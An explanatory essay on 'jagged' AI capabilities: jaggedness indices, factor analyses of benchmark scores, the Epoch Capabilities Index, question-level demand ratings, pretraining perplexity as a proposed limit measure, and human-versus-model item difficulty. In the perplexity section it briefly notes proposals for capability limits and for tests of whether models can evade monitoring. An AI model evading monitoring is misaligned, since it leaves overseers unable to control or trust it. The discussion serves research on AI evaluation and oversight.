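In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux selected two sets of problems. People solved 78 per cent of the first set and 23 per cent of the second, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. Participants could therefore do best by giving the first set to people and the second to the AI. They made 60 choices and saw the result each time, but at the end 34 per cent still gave both sets to the AI. Only 15 per cent did so when the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", without a name or other humanlike features.

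Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer by a language model to its likely success on other questions. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. People trust a more capable model more, even on questions where that trust is unwarranted. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are better evidence about people's habits than about current AI.

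### Putting a number on jaggedness

To measure how uneven an AI system is, researchers need a list of tasks and a group of people for comparison. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) considers three kinds of list. The first is a list of mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Ten or twenty of these are easy to take in, but they come from research on human minds and may leave out things that only AI can do. The second is a list of practical skills, such as coding. These mean more to users, but there are far more of them, and one European catalogue contains about 14,000. The third is a list of what people use AI for. It would suit policymakers, but uses change with the economy and lag behind what AI can do.

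For each task, Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, take the system's score, subtract the human average, and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ. The result is a z-score. A system with a z-score of 1 does better than about 84 per cent of people, if human scores follow a bell curve. Scores beyond 3 or −3 count as 3 or −3, so that one extreme result can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these clipped z-scores:

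*J* = √(average of (*z* − *z̄*)²)

where *z̄* is the system's average z-score. A system that is equally far above or below people at everything has a *J* of 0. With two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the two z-scores.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest for school students who did well in an earlier round. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of picture puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

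| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, score out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1, per cent solved | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 (*z* = −1.02) | 75 (*z* = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index *J* | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better than the average AIME contestant at mathematics and clearly worse than the average person at the puzzles. The two human averages come from different groups, but ordinary adults would do worse at AIME than the contestants did, so the model would also beat the average adult at mathematics while losing at the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro is above the human average on both tests, although its lead is still much larger in mathematics.

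The sizes of *J* are much less reliable. If the models were compared with ordinary adults, both would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. Their *J* would then rise from 1.50 and 0.91 to 2.01 and 1.26, with no change in what either model can do.

*J* also fell between the two models partly because the tests have maximum scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks on AIME and could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations there, compared with 2.59 on ARC-AGI-1. Almost any model that improved a lot would therefore have looked smoother. Even perfect scores on both tests give a *J* of 0.47, because full marks are further above the human average on AIME than on ARC-AGI-1.

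The choice of tests has a similar effect. Suppose a system has a z-score of 2 on every mathematics test and −1 on every visual test. Its *J* is 1.5 with one test of each kind, but 0.9 with nine mathematics tests and one visual test. The choice of tests alone produces this difference, which is as large as the one between the two Gemini models.

Despite these problems, a measure of spread is useful to anyone who judges AI by its worst mistakes. *On Jaggedness* argues that by the time a very uneven system matches people at its weakest tasks, it will be far better than them at the others. For example, if a system with two tasks has a *J* of 1.5 and has just reached the human average at the weaker task, it is 3 standard deviations above the human average at the stronger one. Someone waiting for the last silly mistake to disappear would notice very late how capable the system had become.

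### People are uneven too

People have peaks and gaps too, as a defender of the single scale can reply. *On Jaggedness* accepts this, but adds that AI might be uneven in an "alien way" that human institutions are not built to handle. Morris and colleagues also accept it, so they compare AI with a group's average rather than with any one person. They count a system as smooth if its peaks and gaps resemble the group's.

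Their answer is incomplete because it compares AI with the average person, who by definition has a z-score of 0 on every test. The comparison group therefore has a *J* of 0, however uneven its members are. To find out whether AI is unusually uneven, one has to compare it with individual people.

Morris and colleagues don't calculate *J* for individuals, but their formula implies it. If scores on two tests correlate at *r*, the difference between a person's two z-scores has a variance of 2(1 − *r*). Because *J* is half the size of that difference, its typical value (strictly, the root mean square) is

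√((1 − *r*) / 2)

At a correlation of 0.30, this comes to about 0.59. If scores also follow a bell curve, the same reasoning gives the share of people who are at least as uneven as each Gemini model. Two realistic values come from Niileksela and colleagues, who reported that mathematical skills correlate at 0.30 with visual processing and at 0.52 with reasoning about new problems. ARC-AGI-1 puzzles seem to require both abilities. The last row shows two tests that are nearly the same.

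| Correlation between the tests among people | Typical person's *J* | People with a *J* of at least 0.91 | People with a *J* of at least 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.59 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 90 |
| 0.52 | 0.49 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 470 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 1 in 20,000 | practically nobody |

Taken at face value, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more uneven than nearly everyone, while Gemini 3 Pro was no more uneven than many people. The models would look more unusual if compared with ordinary adults on both tests. With the *J* values above of 2.01 and 1.26 and a correlation of 0.30, about 1 person in 1,500 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1 in 30 as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro. Two tests are too few to settle the question, because a wide gap between two scores is not so rare among people.

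More tests would make it easier to tell whether a system is uneven in the way people are. If all pairs of tests correlate at 0.30, a typical person's *J* rises to 0.79 with ten tests, but people differ less from one another in how uneven they are, so only about 1 person in 5,000 would have a *J* of 1.50 or more. If a system's *J* stayed that high across ten varied tests, all measured against the same group of people, it would be hard to describe the system as uneven in the ordinary human way.

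The last row of the table matters more for the dispute than the size of *J* alone. People often show a gap between mathematics and drawing, but they rarely show one of the same size between two tests whose scores nearly always go together. *J* doesn't distinguish these cases without data on how the tests correlate among people.

Critics of the single scale often have the second kind of gap in mind. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* describes a writer who can't count the words in what he has just written and mixes up his characters' names and ages after ten pages. The post argues that no imaginable upbringing could produce such a person, and concludes that people and AI can't share a one-dimensional scale. Specific failures like these go out of date quickly, but the argument depends only on some such gaps existing at any given time.

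An AI system could cause unusual problems even if its abilities were no more uneven than a typical person's. A firm whose accountant writes badly can ask a colleague who writes well to write the report, but copies of one AI system all have the same weaknesses. Employers also know from long experience which human abilities go together, so they treat a degree or a good interview as a sign of general competence. They can't assume that these signs mean the same thing in an AI system.

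### A few dimensions or gaps everywhere

People who hold the distinct-pattern view disagree about how many dimensions are needed to describe AI, and a moderate version of the view holds that a few are enough. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses 18 scales, each with written instructions for rating how much a task demands of one thing, such as attention or reasoning. People can apply the instructions, but a language model can apply them to thousands of tasks. An AI system's results on the rated tasks then give its profile across the scales. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, these profiles vary with a model's size, way of reasoning and family.

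*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the same approach to jobs. The researchers began with 18 capabilities from cognitive science, including memory for past events and the understanding that objects still exist when out of sight. They had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how heavily each test question relied on each capability. They dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings didn't agree reliably, and further refinement reduced the list to eight. Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with human experts would be, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

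On this view, a low score on one dimension of ability can explain many failures that look separate. According to *The Shape of AI*, a major source of jaggedness is that language models don't permanently learn from new tasks. A system with this weakness would fail at many jobs that seem unrelated, such as looking after a long-standing client or getting used to a new team.

In the moderate version, economists would extend their models rather than give them up. They would replace the single number for the state of AI with several, and the cut-off on a line with a boundary in more dimensions. Some of these dimensions may have nothing to do with ability. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a firm hands over a task only if a machine can do it cheaply and a person can check the result at a reasonable cost. Checking a business strategy is expensive because its effects take a long time to appear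 and only experienced people can judge it. AI use could therefore look jagged even if AI's abilities all lay on one scale, so economists can't infer what AI is able to do from firms' use of it alone.

On a strong version of the view, AI performance can differ sharply even between nearly identical tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which analyses how such gaps affect adoption, describes a model that answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to a similar one. A small change in wording, formatting or the length of the surrounding text can cause the error. If this happens often, no short list of dimensions could explain where a model succeeds and fails, because both questions would receive the same rating on every dimension.

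Examples of this kind are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a language model's answers depend partly on chance. It may get one wording of a question right and another wrong just by luck. Researchers can check by asking each version 20 times. If the model gets each right about 10 times, its chance of success is about 50 per cent on both, and an ordinary item response model with one ability can describe the result. If it gets one version right 19 times and the other only once, the wording matters. Only results of the second kind support the strong version, and researchers can't distinguish the two cases from a single pair of contrasting answers.

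Real gaps between similar tasks might have little effect on average results. Suppose a firm uses AI to process 1,000 invoices and 50 come out wrong. The error rate is 5 per cent whether the mistakes are scattered or all on one supplier's invoices. But a clerk who notices that they are all on one supplier's invoices needs to check only those. If the mistakes depend on small differences in wording that nobody can recognise in advance, she has to check all 1,000 invoices to find them.

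## Whether AI systems differ from one another along one dimension

A language model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and general knowledge too, even if its gaps look strange compared with a person's abilities. This regularity is the best evidence for a single scale. It supports claim (a), that AI systems can be ranked against one another, but quite different processes could produce it, and the forecast depends on which process did.

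### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Old and new AI systems often have no useful benchmark in common. Once the best systems score close to full marks on a benchmark, developers move on to harder ones, on which the old systems would score almost nothing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and relies on systems that have been tested on more than one benchmark, like model Q in this invented example.

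| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | not tested |
| Model Q | 88% | 12% |
| Model R | not tested | 50% |

In the item response formula, a score of 50 per cent means that ability equals difficulty, and 88 per cent means that ability is two units higher. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, Q is two units above P on the old benchmark and R is two units above Q on the new one. R is therefore four units above P, although the two never took the same test. The formula also gives the scores missing from the table. P would score about 2 per cent on the new benchmark, and R about 98 per cent on the old one.

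The real calculation estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses no information about release dates or computing power, yet the estimated capabilities rise roughly in a straight line over time.

The same calculation would produce a ranking even if the old benchmark tested arithmetic and the new one tested vision. The index is evidence for a single scale only because its predicted scores are close to models' actual scores, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports. Epoch AI also found that the index's correlations with individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the index is a combination of those same benchmarks.

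Comparing benchmarks with one another avoids this problem. Epoch AI used rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts the order of models on a mathematics test almost as well as on another coding test.

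The correlation between any one pair of benchmarks is weak evidence, because some pairs share only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. But chance can't explain a median this high across more than a dozen benchmarks.

### Why some studies find one factor and others three

Principal component analysis is a way to count dimensions without assuming that there is only one. It first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

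When Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index, the first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and similar in size, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmark scores. To check which other components were meaningful, Epoch AI compared them with the components of random data of the same shape. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

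The second component gave positive weights to benchmarks of agents using computers or doing office work, and negative weights to some vision tests and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised it as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component measures something other than overall strength.

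Other studies attribute far more of the variation between models to a single dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. If ten human tests all correlated at 0.30, the same method would find a factor that explained 30 per cent. Krakauer's figure of 90 per cent is higher still, but it comes from only five benchmarks.

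Earlier work is just as divided. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance across 591 models. In the same year, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* used a few principal components to forecast models' performance on other tasks. The first component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together for about 97 per cent.

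These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that nine tests fall into three groups of three, with correlations of 0.8 within a group and 0.5 between groups. The first component then accounts for 62 per cent of the variance, and the second and third for 12 per cent each. One researcher could truthfully report a strong general factor and another three factors. A popular rule is to keep every component that accounts for more variance than an average test, here 11 per cent, so researchers who used it would keep three. Researchers who compared the components with random data might keep only the first, because with 29 models noise alone easily produces a second component of that size.

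Whether AI systems appear to differ along one dimension also depends on the mix of tests. A separate factor for vision can appear only if several tests require vision. If only one test in ten does, the analysis can't distinguish what is specific to that test from noise.

### Models of different years differ on everything

Most of these studies pool models released over several years, and later models are better at almost everything. Scores on two tasks can therefore correlate even if the tasks draw on unrelated abilities. In the same way, shoe size correlates with spelling ability among pupils aged six to sixteen, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons.

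The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that two abilities have nothing to do with each other, but each rises by one unit per release year. A third of the models come from each of years 1, 2 and 3, so the year contributes a variance of 2/3 to each ability. Everything else about a model adds random noise with a variance of 0.25, independently for each ability. The correlation between the two abilities is then the share of the variance that they owe to the year:

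0.67 / (0.67 + 0.25) ≈ 0.73

The correlation between the two abilities is zero among models of the same year, although they seem closely related across all three years. A developer choosing between two current models would therefore learn nothing about one ability from the other.

Ten unrelated abilities of this kind would yield a single factor with 73 per cent of the variance, almost the same as the 75 per cent that Haznitrama and colleagues found. Their ten benchmarks could have much more in common than a shared trend, but that figure doesn't establish it. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its rank correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

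Krakauer tested how much the trend explains. His full data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks but include scores for only 42 per cent of the possible combinations, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. He then subtracted from each score the value a straight-line trend predicted for the model's release date. This reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent. If the trend had been the only link between the benchmarks, the share would have dropped to about 20 per cent, or somewhat more in so small a sample.

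This is good evidence that models of the same date also differ mainly along one dimension. The subtraction may remove too much, because if a single ability drove progress from year to year, Krakauer also subtracted the growth in that ability.

Model size, like release date, can raise all scores together. Developers often release a large model and a small, cheap version within months of each other, and the small one is usually worse at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. When he fitted a statistical model in which size affects several abilities and those abilities affect the scores, the dominant factor disappeared. His model also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than one based on principal components did.

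Whether that counts against a single scale depends on what the scale is for. If larger models are better at everything, a forecaster can do well by ranking models by size. But developers choose and pay for a model's size, and greater size could raise all scores through one ability or through many.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. The second figure is based on four models, which can yield at most three components, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even in random data. When Krakauer added models to a pool one at a time, the share hardly changed and ended at 93 per cent.

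His second argument for specialisation is that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative, averaging −0.24, once he removes the general factor. This is mostly arithmetic rather than evidence of trade-offs. The general factor (the first component) is close to an average of the five benchmarks, and deviations from an average must add up to zero. Five deviations of similar size that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the data.

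A sample of 19 models shows some sign of two groups of skills beneath the general factor. With the time trend removed, school arithmetic correlated at 0.90 with short programming exercises, and competition mathematics at 0.86 with advanced science questions, but school arithmetic correlated with advanced science at only 0.47.

### Missing scores and the choice of benchmarks

No developer runs every model on every benchmark, so researchers have to handle missing scores. Krakauer's main analysis excludes models with missing scores, which removes half his sample. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks.

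Filling in missing scores this way can make the data look more one-dimensional than they are. Suppose a model is strong at text but, unlike other such models, weak at reading diagrams, and nobody has tested it on diagrams. The method gives it the diagram score of those other models, which hides the weakness. Even so, Epoch AI's first component accounted for only about half the variance, perhaps because the data contain newer and more varied benchmarks than the other studies used.

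The choice of benchmarks can have an even larger effect. If nine of ten benchmarks test much the same skill and correlate at 0.8, while the tenth tests something unrelated, one factor still accounts for over 70 per cent of the variance. The tenth benchmark's loading (its correlation with the factor) would be near zero. Haznitrama and colleagues found loadings above 0.76 on all ten of their benchmarks, so none of them was unrelated to the rest in this way. High loadings don't rule out a shared trend, though, because the unrelated abilities in the example with release years would have loadings of 0.85.

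An analysis of benchmark scores can't find a dimension that none of the benchmarks measures. Benchmarks favour short tasks that a computer can mark. Developers also work to raise their scores on popular benchmarks, which can make those scores rise together for a reason that doesn't apply to calming an angry customer or running a warehouse. Correlations among benchmarks therefore probably overstate how closely AI's abilities at the economy's tasks are correlated.

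### One underlying ability or many separate purchases

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes their models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Customers want all of them, so developers invest in all of them at once.

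In the contingent world, suppose one company spends ten times as much as another and both divide their spending equally between coding, law and vision. The bigger spender's model is better at all three. A statistician who compared the models of many such companies would find one strong factor, which measures the companies' budgets.

Past AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

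Epoch AI considers the Claude component a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models were excellent at agentic coding but unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries is also evidence for it, but isn't decisive, because a company might buy such material for one industry and find that the training helps in others too.

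Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have been trained on, to see whether the results follow the general factor, as they should in the deep world. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. The published examples are also a biased sample, because tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention than tests on which they do as well as expected.

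Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running such a test when they adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use with patients and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, which favours the deep world. But one part, a set of visual patterns with a missing piece, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97 for the combined score, and from −0.6 to 0.7 for the visual patterns.

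A controlled experiment would give stronger evidence. A developer could train one copy of a partly trained model only on contracts and another only on delivery routes, then give both the same wide range of tests. If the copy trained on contracts also improved at planning routes nearly as much as the other copy, that would be hard to explain in the contingent world. If each improved only at its own subject, the general factor in published scores would have to come from developers working on everything at once. The answer may also differ by training stage, with broad gains from predicting text and narrow ones from later practice.

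The answer matters to economists. In the deep world, AI also gets better at tasks that nobody is working on, so even the tasks of a small trade that can't afford custom training will eventually be automated. In the contingent world, progress can look just as general, but only as long as investors keep paying for it. The order in which AI masters tasks would then depend on what customers will pay for, which is a weak basis for claim (c), that the order stays fixed.

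### Rating the questions in advance

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026, criticises factor analysis for taking its dimensions from the results of whichever models and benchmarks are in the data. Adding new models or dropping a few benchmarks can change the factors, and researchers still have to guess from the weights what each factor means.

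The paper's own method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), instead starts by rating each question on its 18 scales, which start at 0. A question about a rare disease might rate 4 on medical knowledge and 1 on logical reasoning, while a logic puzzle might have the reverse ratings. These ratings depend only on the question, so they stay the same when new models come out.

The researchers had a language model rate the demands of more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, and they collected the answers of 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted the share of correct answers against the level of demand. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. They then trained a separate statistical program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly.

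For well-known models such as GPT-4o, these predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time. They were also more reliable on unfamiliar benchmarks than predictions from programs that worked directly from a question's text. However, the 88 per cent should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting success, which would be 75 per cent for a model that answers 75 per cent of the questions correctly.

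The ability profiles suggest that different ways of improving a model raise different abilities. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step gained most in areas such as logic and abstraction. The ratings also showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their names indicate. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required a lot of specialist knowledge.

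None of this proves that AI has 18 separate abilities. Models that score high on one scale may also score high on most of the others, and a general factor would then reappear among the 18 scores. The scales could also predict answers well just by tracking overall difficulty, since a question that rates high on many of them is a hard question. The fair test would be to predict the same answers from a single overall difficulty rating and see how much accuracy is lost. If the loss were small, a single scale would be enough for most purposes, though someone who needs to know which diagrams a model will misread might still want the 18 separate scales.

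### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a single measure of capability that needs no benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how badly they do this on text they haven't seen. Its logarithm, also called the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure is better.

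In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on computer code from its own files. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 reached 0.91, or 40 per cent. At about 0.76, or 47 per cent, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics.

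Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities, which later training and prompting draw out. This view is close to Epoch AI's deep world. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not exceed each one until they can better understand and monitor their models.

He acknowledged four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies calculate it on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses gains after pretraining, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows its lowest possible value, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Near that value, smaller drops in perplexity would go with larger gains in ability.

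The first weakness may be the easiest to fix. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft ran one of its own models on OpenAI's text and reported a result of 0.819, close to that of the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a reply on behalf of Anthropic by its chief science officer. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection, which compare OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

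| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their index scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but a lower index score than o1 and o3, so a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan writes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". He adds that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning.

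The two measures also show different patterns of progress over the same years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but its perplexity was hardly lower. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Judged by loss alone, progress would look slow for three years and then leap. Mowshowitz also doubts how much the fall in perplexity explains the breakthroughs in mathematics. Both happened while everything else about the models was improving too, so release year is again a confounder.

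Kaplan's figures show that perplexity is not the single scale, but another one could still exist. The Epoch index is also one number, and he wants to use an index of that kind, together with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Pretraining and reinforcement learning could be two ways of raising the same general ability. Or reinforcement learning might mainly improve performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, which also fill the benchmarks. The index would rise in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare models with the same pretraining on tasks that are hard to mark automatically. GPT-4o and o3 might be such models, since their losses are nearly equal.

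Even a perfect ranking of AI systems would not provide the order of tasks that economists' models need. Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. He also says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the levels already reached.

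## Whether people and AI systems find the same tasks hard

If claim (b) were true and tasks had the same order of difficulty for AI as for people, forecasters could rely on existing records of what people find hard. Researchers have tested the claim by placing people and AI systems on a common scale and by comparing their performance on individual questions.

### People on the AI scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a score that means little in human terms, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on the same scale by treating them as extra test-takers. The Lab cautions that a model with the same score as "domain experts" matches their accuracy only on particular closed-ended tests.

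People did not fit the scale well. Skilled generalists, highly educated people working outside their own field, solve about 98 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 picture puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, they score 22 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Many language models have shown the opposite pattern. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes models from 2024 that answered about half of the GPQA questions correctly but struggled to determine whether two lines crossed once or twice.

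A single scale of ability can't reproduce such a crossing. The one-scale index avoided the problem by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

A version from September 2026 puts those benchmarks back and gives each test-taker four abilities. The test-takers include nine human groups, from the average person to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a weight on each ability, and the researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on little else. They also tried a version in which strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, but the calculation did not converge.

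| Axis | Typical tests | Best AI systems in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 picture puzzles | Probably above the average person, but below most other human groups |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, very hard mathematics | Above all nine human groups |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance jobs | About level with skilled generalists |
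| Older question-answering | Reading and common-sense tests from before 2024 | Unknown, because no recent model has taken them |

Models have a large lead over people in science. The best model scored 81 per cent on the hazardous chemistry questions, compared with 43 per cent for people with doctorates in the field. But a high score on these tests requires knowing a little about every part of a subject, and a chemist who has spent twenty years on polymers has little reason to remember the rest of chemistry. Models have scored above every human group on this axis since 2023, when they were far from able to do a scientist's job.

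The positions on the other axes are less certain. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and many sets of abilities fit those scores equally well. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes until the researchers added two assumptions. One favours results that place each new model above its predecessor in the same family. The other requires experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members.

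The second assumption makes human abilities partly nested from the start. It is reasonable for a committee, but a chemist isn't necessarily better at picture puzzles than other graduates. The human data include no ARC-AGI scores for domain experts or top performers, so their lead over AI on the puzzle axis comes from the assumption and from tests that depend only partly on that axis.

The researchers compared the four-axis version with a single scale by checking how well each predicted scores left out of the calculation. The four-axis version did better by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, where each point multiplies the probability given to the actual results by about 2.7. Without the two assumptions, four axes still did better than one by roughly 900 points, so most of the gain comes from the extra axes.

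However, only about 50 of the scores come from people, so most of the gain probably comes from better predictions of AI systems' scores. The gain is therefore stronger evidence that AI systems differ from one another in several ways than that they differ from people. The reversal between picture puzzles and science questions is better evidence that AI systems differ from people, and it is visible without any statistical model.

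The researchers extended recent trends to estimate when AI will overtake the remaining human groups. On the puzzle axis, AI would reach domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. On the agent axis, it would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. These dates come from six of the ten runs. The other four fit the scores equally well but place the human groups differently. In those runs, AI is still below the average person on puzzles and close to passing every group on agent tasks. The data are therefore weak evidence of where people stand relative to AI on these two axes, but the result for science is almost the same in all ten runs.

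### Comparing individual questions

A benchmark score doesn't show which questions a test-taker got wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how difficult the questions on four exams were for students and for 21 language models. The human figures came from real test-takers, including more than 300 medical students for each question on the American medical licensing exam. The researchers estimated difficulty for the language models by treating each one as a student in the simplest item response model.

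| | Medical licensing | English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between human and model difficulty | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Hardest third for people: questions that at least 90% of models solve | 70% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Other two thirds: questions that at least 90% of models solve | 78% | 42% | 56% | 66% |
| Easiest third for people: questions that most models fail | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.3% |

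The third row, which follows from the other published figures, shows that how hard people find a question gives some indication of how hard models will find it. In SAT mathematics, nearly all models solve about two thirds of the easier questions but only one third of the hardest ones. In medicine, though, the questions that students find hardest are barely harder for the models than the rest.

The last row favours the single-scale view. Of the questions that nearly every student gets right, almost none were missed by most of the 21 models, even though the models included weak ones from 2023. There would be more such questions if AI's abilities had no relation to people's. On these exams, nearly all the models' surprising results are correct answers to questions that people find hard.

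The correlations probably understate the agreement. When nearly every model answers the same three quarters of the medical questions correctly, the results can't show which of those questions are harder. With only 21 models, luck also affects the share that answers each question correctly. If each model has an 80 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, that share will typically differ from 80 per cent by about 9 percentage points.

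Other evidence suggests that models' difficulties partly differ from people's. Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how hard each question was for students. On average, a model gave a higher estimate to a question it answered wrongly than to one it answered correctly only 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found similarly modest agreement. On the set of reading questions with the highest agreement, the correlation between models' and students' chances of success ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. On school tests from a national American assessment, the correlations were mostly low. The equivalent correlation for people was close to 1, partly because the estimates of human difficulty came from the same people's answers.

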